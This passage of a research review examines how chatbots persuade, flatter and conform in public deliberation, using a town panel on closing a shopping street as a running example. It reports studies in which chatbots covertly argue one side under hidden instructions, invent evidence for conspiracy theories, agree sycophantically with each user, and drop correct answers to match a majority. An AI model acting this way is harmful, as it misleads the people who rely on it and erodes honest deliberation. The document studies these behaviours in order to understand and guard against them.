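### Changing minds and getting people to act

A change on a rating scale does not always lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 people in the UK who talked to chatbots about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs, and could then sign with their real names and email addresses. In September 2025, conversation with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In March 2026, with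 a new set of strategies and models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants were also more willing to direct money to the organisations behind the petitions.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Asking for facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in 2026 it was the least effective of eight ways to obtain signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot free to combine all the techniques. Effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated, but the first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only eight, too few to rule out a modest link.

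The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported a petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already had. This suggests that a chatbot might also affect a deliberation by encouraging supporters of the street closure to attend and speak up, without changing anyone's mind about traffic. A study that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

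All of these researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. People ordinarily use chatbots for other things, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its message into conversations about something else.

In May 2025 users who asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about baseball or sinus treatments got replies that brought up an alleged "white genocide" of South Africans. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with this episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could alter a chatbot's instructions or training to steer what millions of users believe. Grok's insertions were so clumsy that people noticed them, but a chatbot that subtly favoured certain sources and arguments might go undetected.

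To test the subtler version, the researchers built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for a further eight weeks, from August 2026, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

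Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would mean swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point swing was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect was small partly because basic income hardly came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. They then added an economic news story to the home page and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered basic income.

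Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the message also did little to the people who received it. Even if the whole effect came from people to whom the chatbot had argued its side, it would be only 0.068 standard deviations among them. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but they did not change their minds more than others. Velez and colleagues suggest that a remark about basic income in a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words in the typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the typical open one.

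The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot pushed users harder would risk losing customers, which gives it some reason to hold back. Panel members have less of this protection because they usually cannot switch to a rival facilitator.

### Would covert persuasion work better in a deliberation?

The field experiment's finding of weak covert persuasion may not apply to a panel that uses a chatbot. The panel's members have met specifically to discuss the shopping street, so the chatbot does not have to wait for an opening or limit itself to a passing remark. If covert persuasion was weak in the experiment because the remarks were rare and brief, it should be stronger in the panel.

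The field experiment provides some direct evidence for this. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some talked to a chatbot with hidden instructions to present social media more favourably, and others to one instructed to give a balanced account. The slanted chatbot moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the covert effect on basic income, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. A private adviser with a hidden slant would be in almost the same position as that chatbot, so the argument is fairly strong for private advisers.

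The effects in this section come almost entirely from chatbots explicitly told to take a side. Facilitators normally are not told to persuade, so these effects are weaker evidence about them. A chatbot may still move people without such instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model that was not told to push either way shifted opinion significantly compared with a control group, although by much less than the more effective of the two persuasive versions. But the neutral adviser that Google DeepMind and MIT tested did not change its groups' final positions.

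*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence from live groups. In groups of three, 879 people held five-minute discussions about how to divide real money among charities. The facilitators were small, fast models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with instructions that told them to help the group agree and favoured no charity. Even so, they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the shifts occurred, so their level of trust would not have revealed the shifts.

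This is preliminary evidence of a chatbot steering people without being told to. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and with nine charities and several facilitators to compare, the largest shift will look impressive partly by chance. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found no significant effect of a GPT-4o facilitator on groups' final choices in a task where one option was objectively the best.

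Other members can also challenge what the chatbot says. If it tells the panel that trade rose after a closure elsewhere, the shopkeeper can ask which shops it counted. This is probably the best protection a group has, but none of these experiments tests the same persuasive chatbot on both individuals and groups, so how much it helps is unknown. It also works only when the chatbot speaks to the whole group.

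Groups sometimes discount what a chatbot says, but this resistance may not last. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 96 Koreans in groups of four, senior members gave less weight to messages because an AI appeared to have written them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play a game in which they had to agree on a description of an abstract shape. People at first avoided phrases from partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted those phrases as they approached the group's norm. People led the consensus when agents made up an eighth of the group, but agents led it when they made up three-quarters. The players had nothing to lose by agreeing on a description, so people with a livelihood at stake may hold out longer.

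Concern is therefore most justified when a chatbot advises people privately and follows hidden instructions. The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot that facilitates openly, with no instruction to take a side, shifts people's views slightly and in directions that are hard to predict.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Persuasive chatbots would be less worrying if they were better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. True claims usually have more good evidence behind them, which is some reason to expect this, but a chatbot that can invent evidence can make whatever case sounds best.

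In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Using theories that participants were unsure about made the comparison fair, because no one was already committed to one side. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

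The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed the safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that was not significant. The ordinary GPT-4o, with safeguards, promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively. On average, then, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing for a conspiracy, but it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it raised theirs by as much.

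When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking one stayed at about 11. The model did not promote the theory in roughly 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

When it did comply, however, it kept 64 per cent of the ordinary model's persuasive effect. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. The one-sided briefing on street closures had the same fault. Telling a chatbot to be accurate makes it invent less, but does not stop it from presenting facts selectively, and checking its claims one at a time will not detect that selectiveness.

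In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude and more than 80 per cent for the other two. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but capable models do not always resist them.

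After the first experiment, the researchers told the participants whom the chatbot had misled what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. This correction worked well: belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The result is encouraging for a panel, which may include someone who can correct a false claim. But the researchers' correction was immediate, addressed each claim and included an admission that the chatbot had been misleading. A panel member who only half remembers that the figures were different cannot offer all of that.

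The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Debunking had a large effect on what they were willing to post, but promotion had little, even when it changed their beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about repeating something that may be false. This caution is good for public discussion but may cause a problem in a deliberation. If a member privately believes a false claim but is reluctant to repeat it, nobody has the chance to correct it, and the member can still act on it in a secret ballot.

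The evidence concerns factual claims, but many of the panel's disagreements are not factual. Fact-checkers cannot settle whether a safer street is worth some lost trade. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate can help keep the figures in that argument correct, but it does not prevent the chatbot from influencing how much weight members give them.

### Warning people beforehand

If people cannot easily spot a misleading argument, it may help to warn them to expect one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued against their view.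 GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the second.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. They did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue gave no detectable further protection. In the second experiment alone, the effect of the general warning just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

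Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but in one experiment a prominent label saying so did not make a chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the label on 1,500 adults in the UK, using a GPT-5.6 model instructed to persuade with facts and conceal its aim. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label added almost no information. When the label came with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

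A panel could copy this by printing the facilitator's instructions on the agenda. If the council printed the real instructions, this would directly address the case where it secretly tells its chatbot to favour closure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure depends on what the organisation chooses to report, and they would make disclosures binding and open to audit. Printing the instructions would do less about bias from training, which no instruction mentions. In the experiment, people who had read the instructions still shifted their views half as much as those who had not.

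Warnings might also make people discount good arguments, but *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found no sign of this when chatbots debunked conspiracy theories that people already believed. In one of its two experiments, which had 2,193 participants in total, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken its effect. Nor did telling the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. Only taking away its facts and arguments substantially reduced the change in belief. A warning that weakens a debatable political argument may therefore not weaken one backed by strong evidence. But the studies also differed in their topics and participants, and none of the three gave people the same warning before an accurate and a misleading argument about the same question.

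## Sycophancy and conformity in chatbots

A chatbot can distort a discussion even when it has no instructions to take a side. It can do this through sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement with its user, or through conformity, which is changing its answer to be closer to the majority's just because most people hold that view. On the shopping-street panel, a sycophantic private adviser would tell the shopkeeper that trade will suffer and the parent that it won't. A conforming facilitator would start to predict a loss of trade once six of the ten members had predicted one.

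### Agreement, politeness and new evidence

Agreeing with someone is not a fault in itself. Suppose a chatbot tells the shopkeeper that sales rose after a closure in another town. If she points out that the survey covered only cafés and the chatbot withdraws the claim, it has responded to new evidence. If it withdraws the claim only because she says she doesn't believe it, it is being sycophantic. A polite chatbot would instead tell her that her worry is understandable but the figures stand.

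Politeness can become sycophancy, for instance when a chatbot softens a criticism so much that the listener misses it. An objection without reasons still carries some information if the person making it knows the subject, as a shopkeeper knows her customers. One way to check for sycophancy is to keep the facts fixed and change the speaker. If a parent would have got the opposite answer from the shopkeeper's on the same facts, the chatbot was responding to the person and not to the evidence.

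Conformity poses a similar difficulty, because a majority is sometimes worth following. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between informational influence, where people follow others because the others may know something, and normative influence, where they do so to win acceptance or avoid conflict. If six panel members have each counted the cars on a different day, their agreement is good evidence and a chatbot ought to take it into account. But it would be a mistake for the chatbot to count them as six sources if they had all read the same leaflet.

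### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy even when no one intends it. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers, one of which agrees with them, and they choose the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. Each rater's bias is slight, but training turns it into a consistent reward for agreement, which then affects every answer the model gives.

People do seem to be biased towards sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people read or take part in conversations with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model about personal conflicts. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

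In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in trials with users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead.

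User ratings will not necessarily make chatbots ever more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary model. However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model.

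Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people rated a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. Users apparently like about as much agreement as they already get. That is poor reassurance for a panel, since members asked to rate their advisers might mark down the one least willing to give way. (Naveed and Fain could not tell whether their participants disliked the disagreement itself or the tone in which the chatbot expressed it.)

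### Measuring sycophancy

One common test is to challenge a model's answer and see whether it changes. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. Each question had four options, one of them correct. After the model answered, the user suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and the model could keep its answer or switch. GPT-5.4, the one leading commercial model in the test, switched on between 7 and 20 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, switched on between 23 and 52 per cent.

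Users can sway a chatbot more by persisting. Naveed and Fain asked their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini questions that invite common misconceptions, then repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. By the end, the ordinary version was right on 59.6 per cent of the questions, the accuracy-first version on 81.9 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7 per cent. All four had scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a separate general-knowledge test in which nobody challenged them. The instructions therefore changed how readily the model gave way but had little effect on what it could answer when unchallenged. A panel could add the accuracy-first instruction to its own chatbot for free, though its members might like the chatbot less.

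Pushback tests work best when the question has a right answer. For disputes about conduct or values, researchers can describe the same conflict from each side and see whether the model supports both people. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 such pairs from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both that they did nothing wrong.

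This test suits collective deliberation well, because a chatbot advising the shopkeeper and the parent separately is in the same position. However, the researchers allowed the model only two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, without explanation. Both people in a dispute may have behaved reasonably, so some of the answers counted as sycophantic may have been fair.

Klem and Peters also used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They measured whether models validated these people, softened criticism of them or accepted their account of the situation without question. They submitted every prompt through both the consumer app and the interface programmers use to build their own software. The table combines all four measures.

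| Model | Sycophantic responses through the developers' interface (%) | Sycophantic responses in the consumer app (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 60.5 |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in the app than through the developers' interface. DeepSeek's model was the exception because of the paired disputes, where it sided with both people in 82.3 per cent of cases through the developers' interface and 43.0 per cent in the app. On the same test, ChatGPT sided with both people more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. The researchers could not identify the cause, but consumer apps add hidden instructions and other features, some of which may encourage warmth. Differences between the rows also need careful interpretation, since some validation and indirectness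 is ordinary tact, and the results describe products that companies keep changing.

Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96 per cent of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through the developers' interface. Published rates may therefore understate sycophancy in the apps that panel members consult on their phones. They may be more accurate for a chatbot facilitator that a council has built through the developers' interface, provided that the council's instructions do not change its behaviour.

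### What sycophantic chatbots do to their users

A chatbot's sycophancy may not affect users' judgement, because they may ignore the flattery or allow for it. Experiments on whether it does have produced conflicting results, partly because they compare different things.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises a study by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same study, which covered four highly polarised issues. Attitudes sometimes shifted, but only with models that the researchers had explicitly made sycophantic or anti-sycophantic. The study is therefore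 better evidence of what a very agreeable chatbot could do than of what ordinary chatbots were doing in 2025.

Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and estimated how likely they were to be right, and the chatbot gave them another example between rounds. An example such as 8, 10, 12 fits the wrong guess, while 2, 8, 14 would reveal the mistake.

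Only 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule with the ordinary chatbot, compared with 29.5 per cent when the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers regardless of the person's guess. With a chatbot instructed to confirm each guess, 8.4 per cent succeeded, which was not significantly different from the ordinary chatbot's rate, and the two raised people's confidence by similar amounts. A chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever did slightly better, at 11.8 per cent. The choice of examples, rather than the compliments, seems to have held people back.

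The gap between 5.9 and 29.5 per cent may be somewhat exaggerated, because more people in the random group failed to finish and those who persisted may have been better at the puzzle. The result is still relevant to a panel. If the shopkeeper asks for examples of closures that damaged trade, a chatbot can give her three true ones and leave her more confident in a general rule that the examples do not support.

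Personal conflicts are closer to what divides a panel. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who got the non-sycophantic version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. But everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the result does not show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

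Conlon and Schwardmann did include a comparison without a chatbot, and their results were much more favourable. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, to one instructed to be more sycophantic before others, and to no chatbot before the rest. This produced about 10,000 conversations.

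The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who used no chatbot. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who used no chatbot (p = 0.34). Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that AI advice would drive people's choices apart.

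The most likely explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot can still be informative. In this experiment it gave some opposing arguments, and people's choices converged more when it gave a larger share of them or stated more facts. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Users may also have learned to discount its agreement, which would explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less.

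Naveed and Fain found no overall effect on how often people changed their minds, which happened in about 37 per cent of discussions with either version of GPT-5.4-mini. However, people's confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary one. The overall test of this result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.056), but it suggests that counting changes of opinion can miss an effect on confidence.

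These findings are consistent if the harm comes mainly from what a sycophantic chatbot leaves out. In the number puzzle, users could learn only from the chatbot's examples, and the ordinary model did badly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants heard some of the other side. A panel deciding whether to worry about private advisers should therefore look more at whether those advisers volunteer contrary evidence than at how warm their tone is.

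### Two members and two agreeable advisers

Sycophancy can affect a group more than its effect on any single user would suggest, because users start from different positions. Suppose a shopkeeper in the group is 60 per cent sure that closing a street will reduce trade, and a parent is 60 per cent sure that it won't. Each asks a private chatbot, which agrees. Both assume that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with them if they are right as if they are wrong.

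A person who is 60 per cent sure has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Under Bayes's rule, an answer that triples those odds raises them to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. If each member asks again, gets the same answer and treats it as fresh evidence, the odds become 13.5 to 1, or 93 per cent.

If the chatbots would have agreed with anybody, they were equally likely to agree whether the member was right or wrong. The correct multiplier was therefore one, and both members should have stayed 60 per cent confident in their own views. Instead, the shopkeeper now puts the chance of a fall in trade at 93 per cent and the parent puts it at 7 per cent. Their estimates began 20 points apart and are now 86 points apart. Their average is still 50 per cent, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

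Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. In their model, a user has a range of hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them. The chatbot then produces an example that this hypothesis would predict, and the user updates as though the example had come from the world. Averaged over all users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, but each user becomes steadily more confident in the hypothesis they mentioned. This happens even if users are neither biased nor vain, as long as they are wrong about where the example came from.

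Conformity would have the opposite effect on the two members. Suppose a single facilitator notes that most of the panel expects trade to fall, adopts that view and announces it to everyone. If both members again treat the announcement as three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, the shopkeeper's confidence that trade will fall rises from 60 to 82 per cent, and the parent's from 40 to 67. They are now 15 points apart and both expect trade to fall, but again neither has learned anything about trade.

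Real users would probably be less gullible. If members know that the chatbot agrees with people 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 75 per cent when they are wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by only 1.2, which raises their confidence from 60 per cent to 64. Conlon and Schwardmann give roughly this explanation for why sycophancy did so little damage in their experiment. The danger is greatest for people who don't know how agreeable their chatbot is, and the large differences between apps and developers' interfaces make that hard to know.

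Some researchers think that one-sided help could benefit a group. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to argue with each other. People are biased toward their own side when they look for arguments, but they are good at finding flaws in other people's. If the shopkeeper looks for every reason against closure and the parent for every reason in favour, they divide the work, and the panel can then test both cases.

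de Jong and colleagues therefore suggest that members first form their own views without a chatbot. The chatbot would then help them to express those views, with some light affirmation, and finally raise the objections they are likely to meet. This is a proposal and not an experiment. It also depends on members who disagree, care about the truth and listen to one another. Members who all leaned the same way would simply reinforce each other.

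The proposal is more persuasive about arguments than about confidence. A chatbot that helps the shopkeeper find better evidence gives the panel something to examine, but if it just tells her she is right, the panel gains nothing and she may be less inclined to listen at 93 per cent confidence. The proposal depends heavily on its last step, in which the chatbot raises objections, and a sycophantic chatbot is likely to do this badly. The adviser that improved group discussions in the trial by Google DeepMind and MIT was neutral and asked questions, so that trial does not show whether a partisan helper would do as well.

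### Asch's experiment with models

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see. A participant sat with seven to nine others, all secretly working for Asch, and had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On some trials the others spoke first and all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about 32 per cent of the time. If just one of the others gave the right answer, that figure fell to about 5.5 per cent.

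Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open models. Each model saw a question followed by the answers of seven supposed participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The questions included a text version of Asch's line-comparison task as well as science and logic problems. The researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly by itself, so every time it joined the majority, it gave up a right answer.

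The models joined the majority in 13.3 per cent of cases when they had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning before answering, the rate fell to 6.7 per cent. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, joined the majority in 40.8 per cent of cases without reasoning, while none of the others exceeded 16.9 per cent. On eight of the nine tasks, the two smallest models joined the majority in 27.8 per cent of cases without reasoning and 14.3 per cent with it, compared with 7.1 and 2.6 per cent for the four largest.

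A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants but did not help the models on average. When one of the seven gave the right answer, the conformity rate without reasoning was practically unchanged, at 14.1 per cent. The larger models became slightly more independent, but some smaller ones gave in more often and generally abandoned the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to becoming a minority. If a panel's facilitator behaved like these smaller models, it might not be swayed by the bus driver who knows that the diversion is too narrow.

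Without reasoning, models also conformed more often when the researchers labelled the seven other participants as AI assistants (17.4 per cent of the time) than when they labelled them as human (11.8 per cent). When one human gave the right answer against six AI assistants, the models sided with the assistants in 20 per cent of cases without reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it. A panel that used several chatbots alongside its human members would have some reason to test for this effect, although the labels were only words in a prompt.

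These 12 models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested newer models against three peers that gave wrong answers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25 per cent and Qwen3.6-27B on 39 per cent. The older Llama-3.1-8B gave in on 90 per cent, though with a different prompt format. The larger Qwen model gave in more often than the smaller one, so a panel cannot assume that a bigger model will resist a majority.

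Small changes to the test also had large effects. Qwen3.5-4B could normally see its earlier answer when it answered again. Hiding that answer raised the share of questions on which it conformed from 8 to 89 per cent. A conformity rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and a chatbot facilitator that keeps a record of its first estimate may behave very differently from one that doesn't.

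Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity, using questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain, and the peers all answered Rome. The researchers decoded each model's activity just before it replied. In three of the four models, this activity still contained detectable traces of Spain when the model adopted the peers' answer of Rome. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, they found such traces in all four.

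These traces suggest that a model can state the majority's answer while still computing some of the steps that lead to its own. They do not amount to a private belief, and they were much stronger in one model than in the others. If several AI agents debate a question and agree, their agreement may therefore make the answer look better supported by the arguments than it was.

Models also conform on questions with no established correct answer, which account for most of the panel's disagreements. Bito and colleagues told six models that they were attending a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave each model a private preference and said that other members preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models voted with the others more often when their vote would be public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote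 alone, but it conformed much more when the vote would also affect a later evaluation of its performance.

Answering in public gives a model no information about fruit, so an informational motive cannot explain the difference. The models may simply have reproduced how people behave in stories about meetings. Whatever the cause, if the result carries over to a synthetic participant with a vote, such as the one on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, voting in public could affect its choices.

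### Repetition and uncertainty

When a chatbot changes its answer to match a majority, researchers usually interpret the change as a response to the people in that majority. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines of text that each asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. The lines were attributed to numbered people in one condition, to a panel of expert professors in another, and to no one in a third.

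The six unattributed statements made the models abandon 66.5 per cent of their correct answers. Attributing the statements to experts raised this to 79.4 per cent, while attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4 per cent. Simply asking the models to check their answers made them abandon only 10.3 per cent. The effect persisted when the six statements were worded differently, but almost disappeared when they named an option that did not exist. The models were therefore responding to the repetition of a possible answer, whether or not anyone appeared to hold it.

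This makes the word "conformity" misleading for much of what such tests measure. It is also a practical problem for summarisers and facilitators, which read long records of what people have written. If one resident's claim about lost trade appears in the minutes, a newspaper article and three copied emails, a model like these could give it more weight each time. Repetition also helped when the text was right, as six correct statements with no speaker corrected 63.1 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Deleting repetitions could therefore remove useful evidence unless someone checks which of them are independent.

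The model's own uncertainty is another reason for switching. Guo and colleagues measured it by asking the same question up to 100 times before any user objected, and then calculating the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

p(a) is the share of times the model chose option a. H is zero if the model always gives the same answer, one bit if it splits evenly between two answers, and two bits if it splits evenly between four. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5 per cent of the economics questions where its entropy had been zero, and on 21.9 per cent of those where its answers had varied. The difference was much larger for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched on 7.0 and 77.2 per cent respectively.

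Guo and colleagues count only switches at zero entropy as pure sycophancy. An uncertain model may have some reason to follow a user who sounds confident. The distinction changes the overall picture only modestly. Across the seven models, the average switching rate in economics was 12.6 per cent for all questions and 10.1 per cent for those at zero entropy. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

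Uncertainty also mattered in the tests with majorities. Soffer and colleagues found that each model conformed most on the kinds of task that were hardest for models. But high confidence did little to protect Hu and Qu's small models. Even when a model had put more than 99 per cent probability on its first answer, the unattributed lines changed that answer more than half the time. After switching, the models were usually just as confident in the wrong answer, so a panel could not necessarily tell from a facilitator's reported confidence that its answer had changed.

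### From scripted peers to people

Tests among models do not show what a chatbot does among people. The seven peers in Soffer's experiment were lines of text that each stated a letter and gave no reasons. Soffer and colleagues reply that a model receives everything as text, so a scripted answer is the same to it as a live one. That is a fair defence of using the test to measure how a model responds to a given input, but the test does not show whether panel members would notice the chatbot changing its answer, follow it or argue with it. Real members also explain themselves, change their minds and know things that the chatbot doesn't.

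De Jong and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people conformed to a smaller majority when it included a language model. A chatbot that joined the panel's majority might therefore increase the pressure to conform more than one additional person would. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, facilitators changed how live groups divided their money, but these changes cannot be attributed to conformity because the groups had no planted majority for the facilitator to follow.

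A direct test would have several people discuss a question with a chatbot facilitator while researchers varied how many of them began on each side. The researchers could then check whether the facilitator's statements followed the majority, and whether the members followed the facilitator. Until a panel has such evidence about its own chatbot, it can use a precaution that Soffer and colleagues recommend for groups of AI agents, in which each gives its answer before seeing anyone else's. If the facilitator and all ten members wrote down their estimates of lost trade before the meeting, the panel could at least see who had changed their estimate and ask why.

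## Groupthink and trials of chatbots in live group discussions

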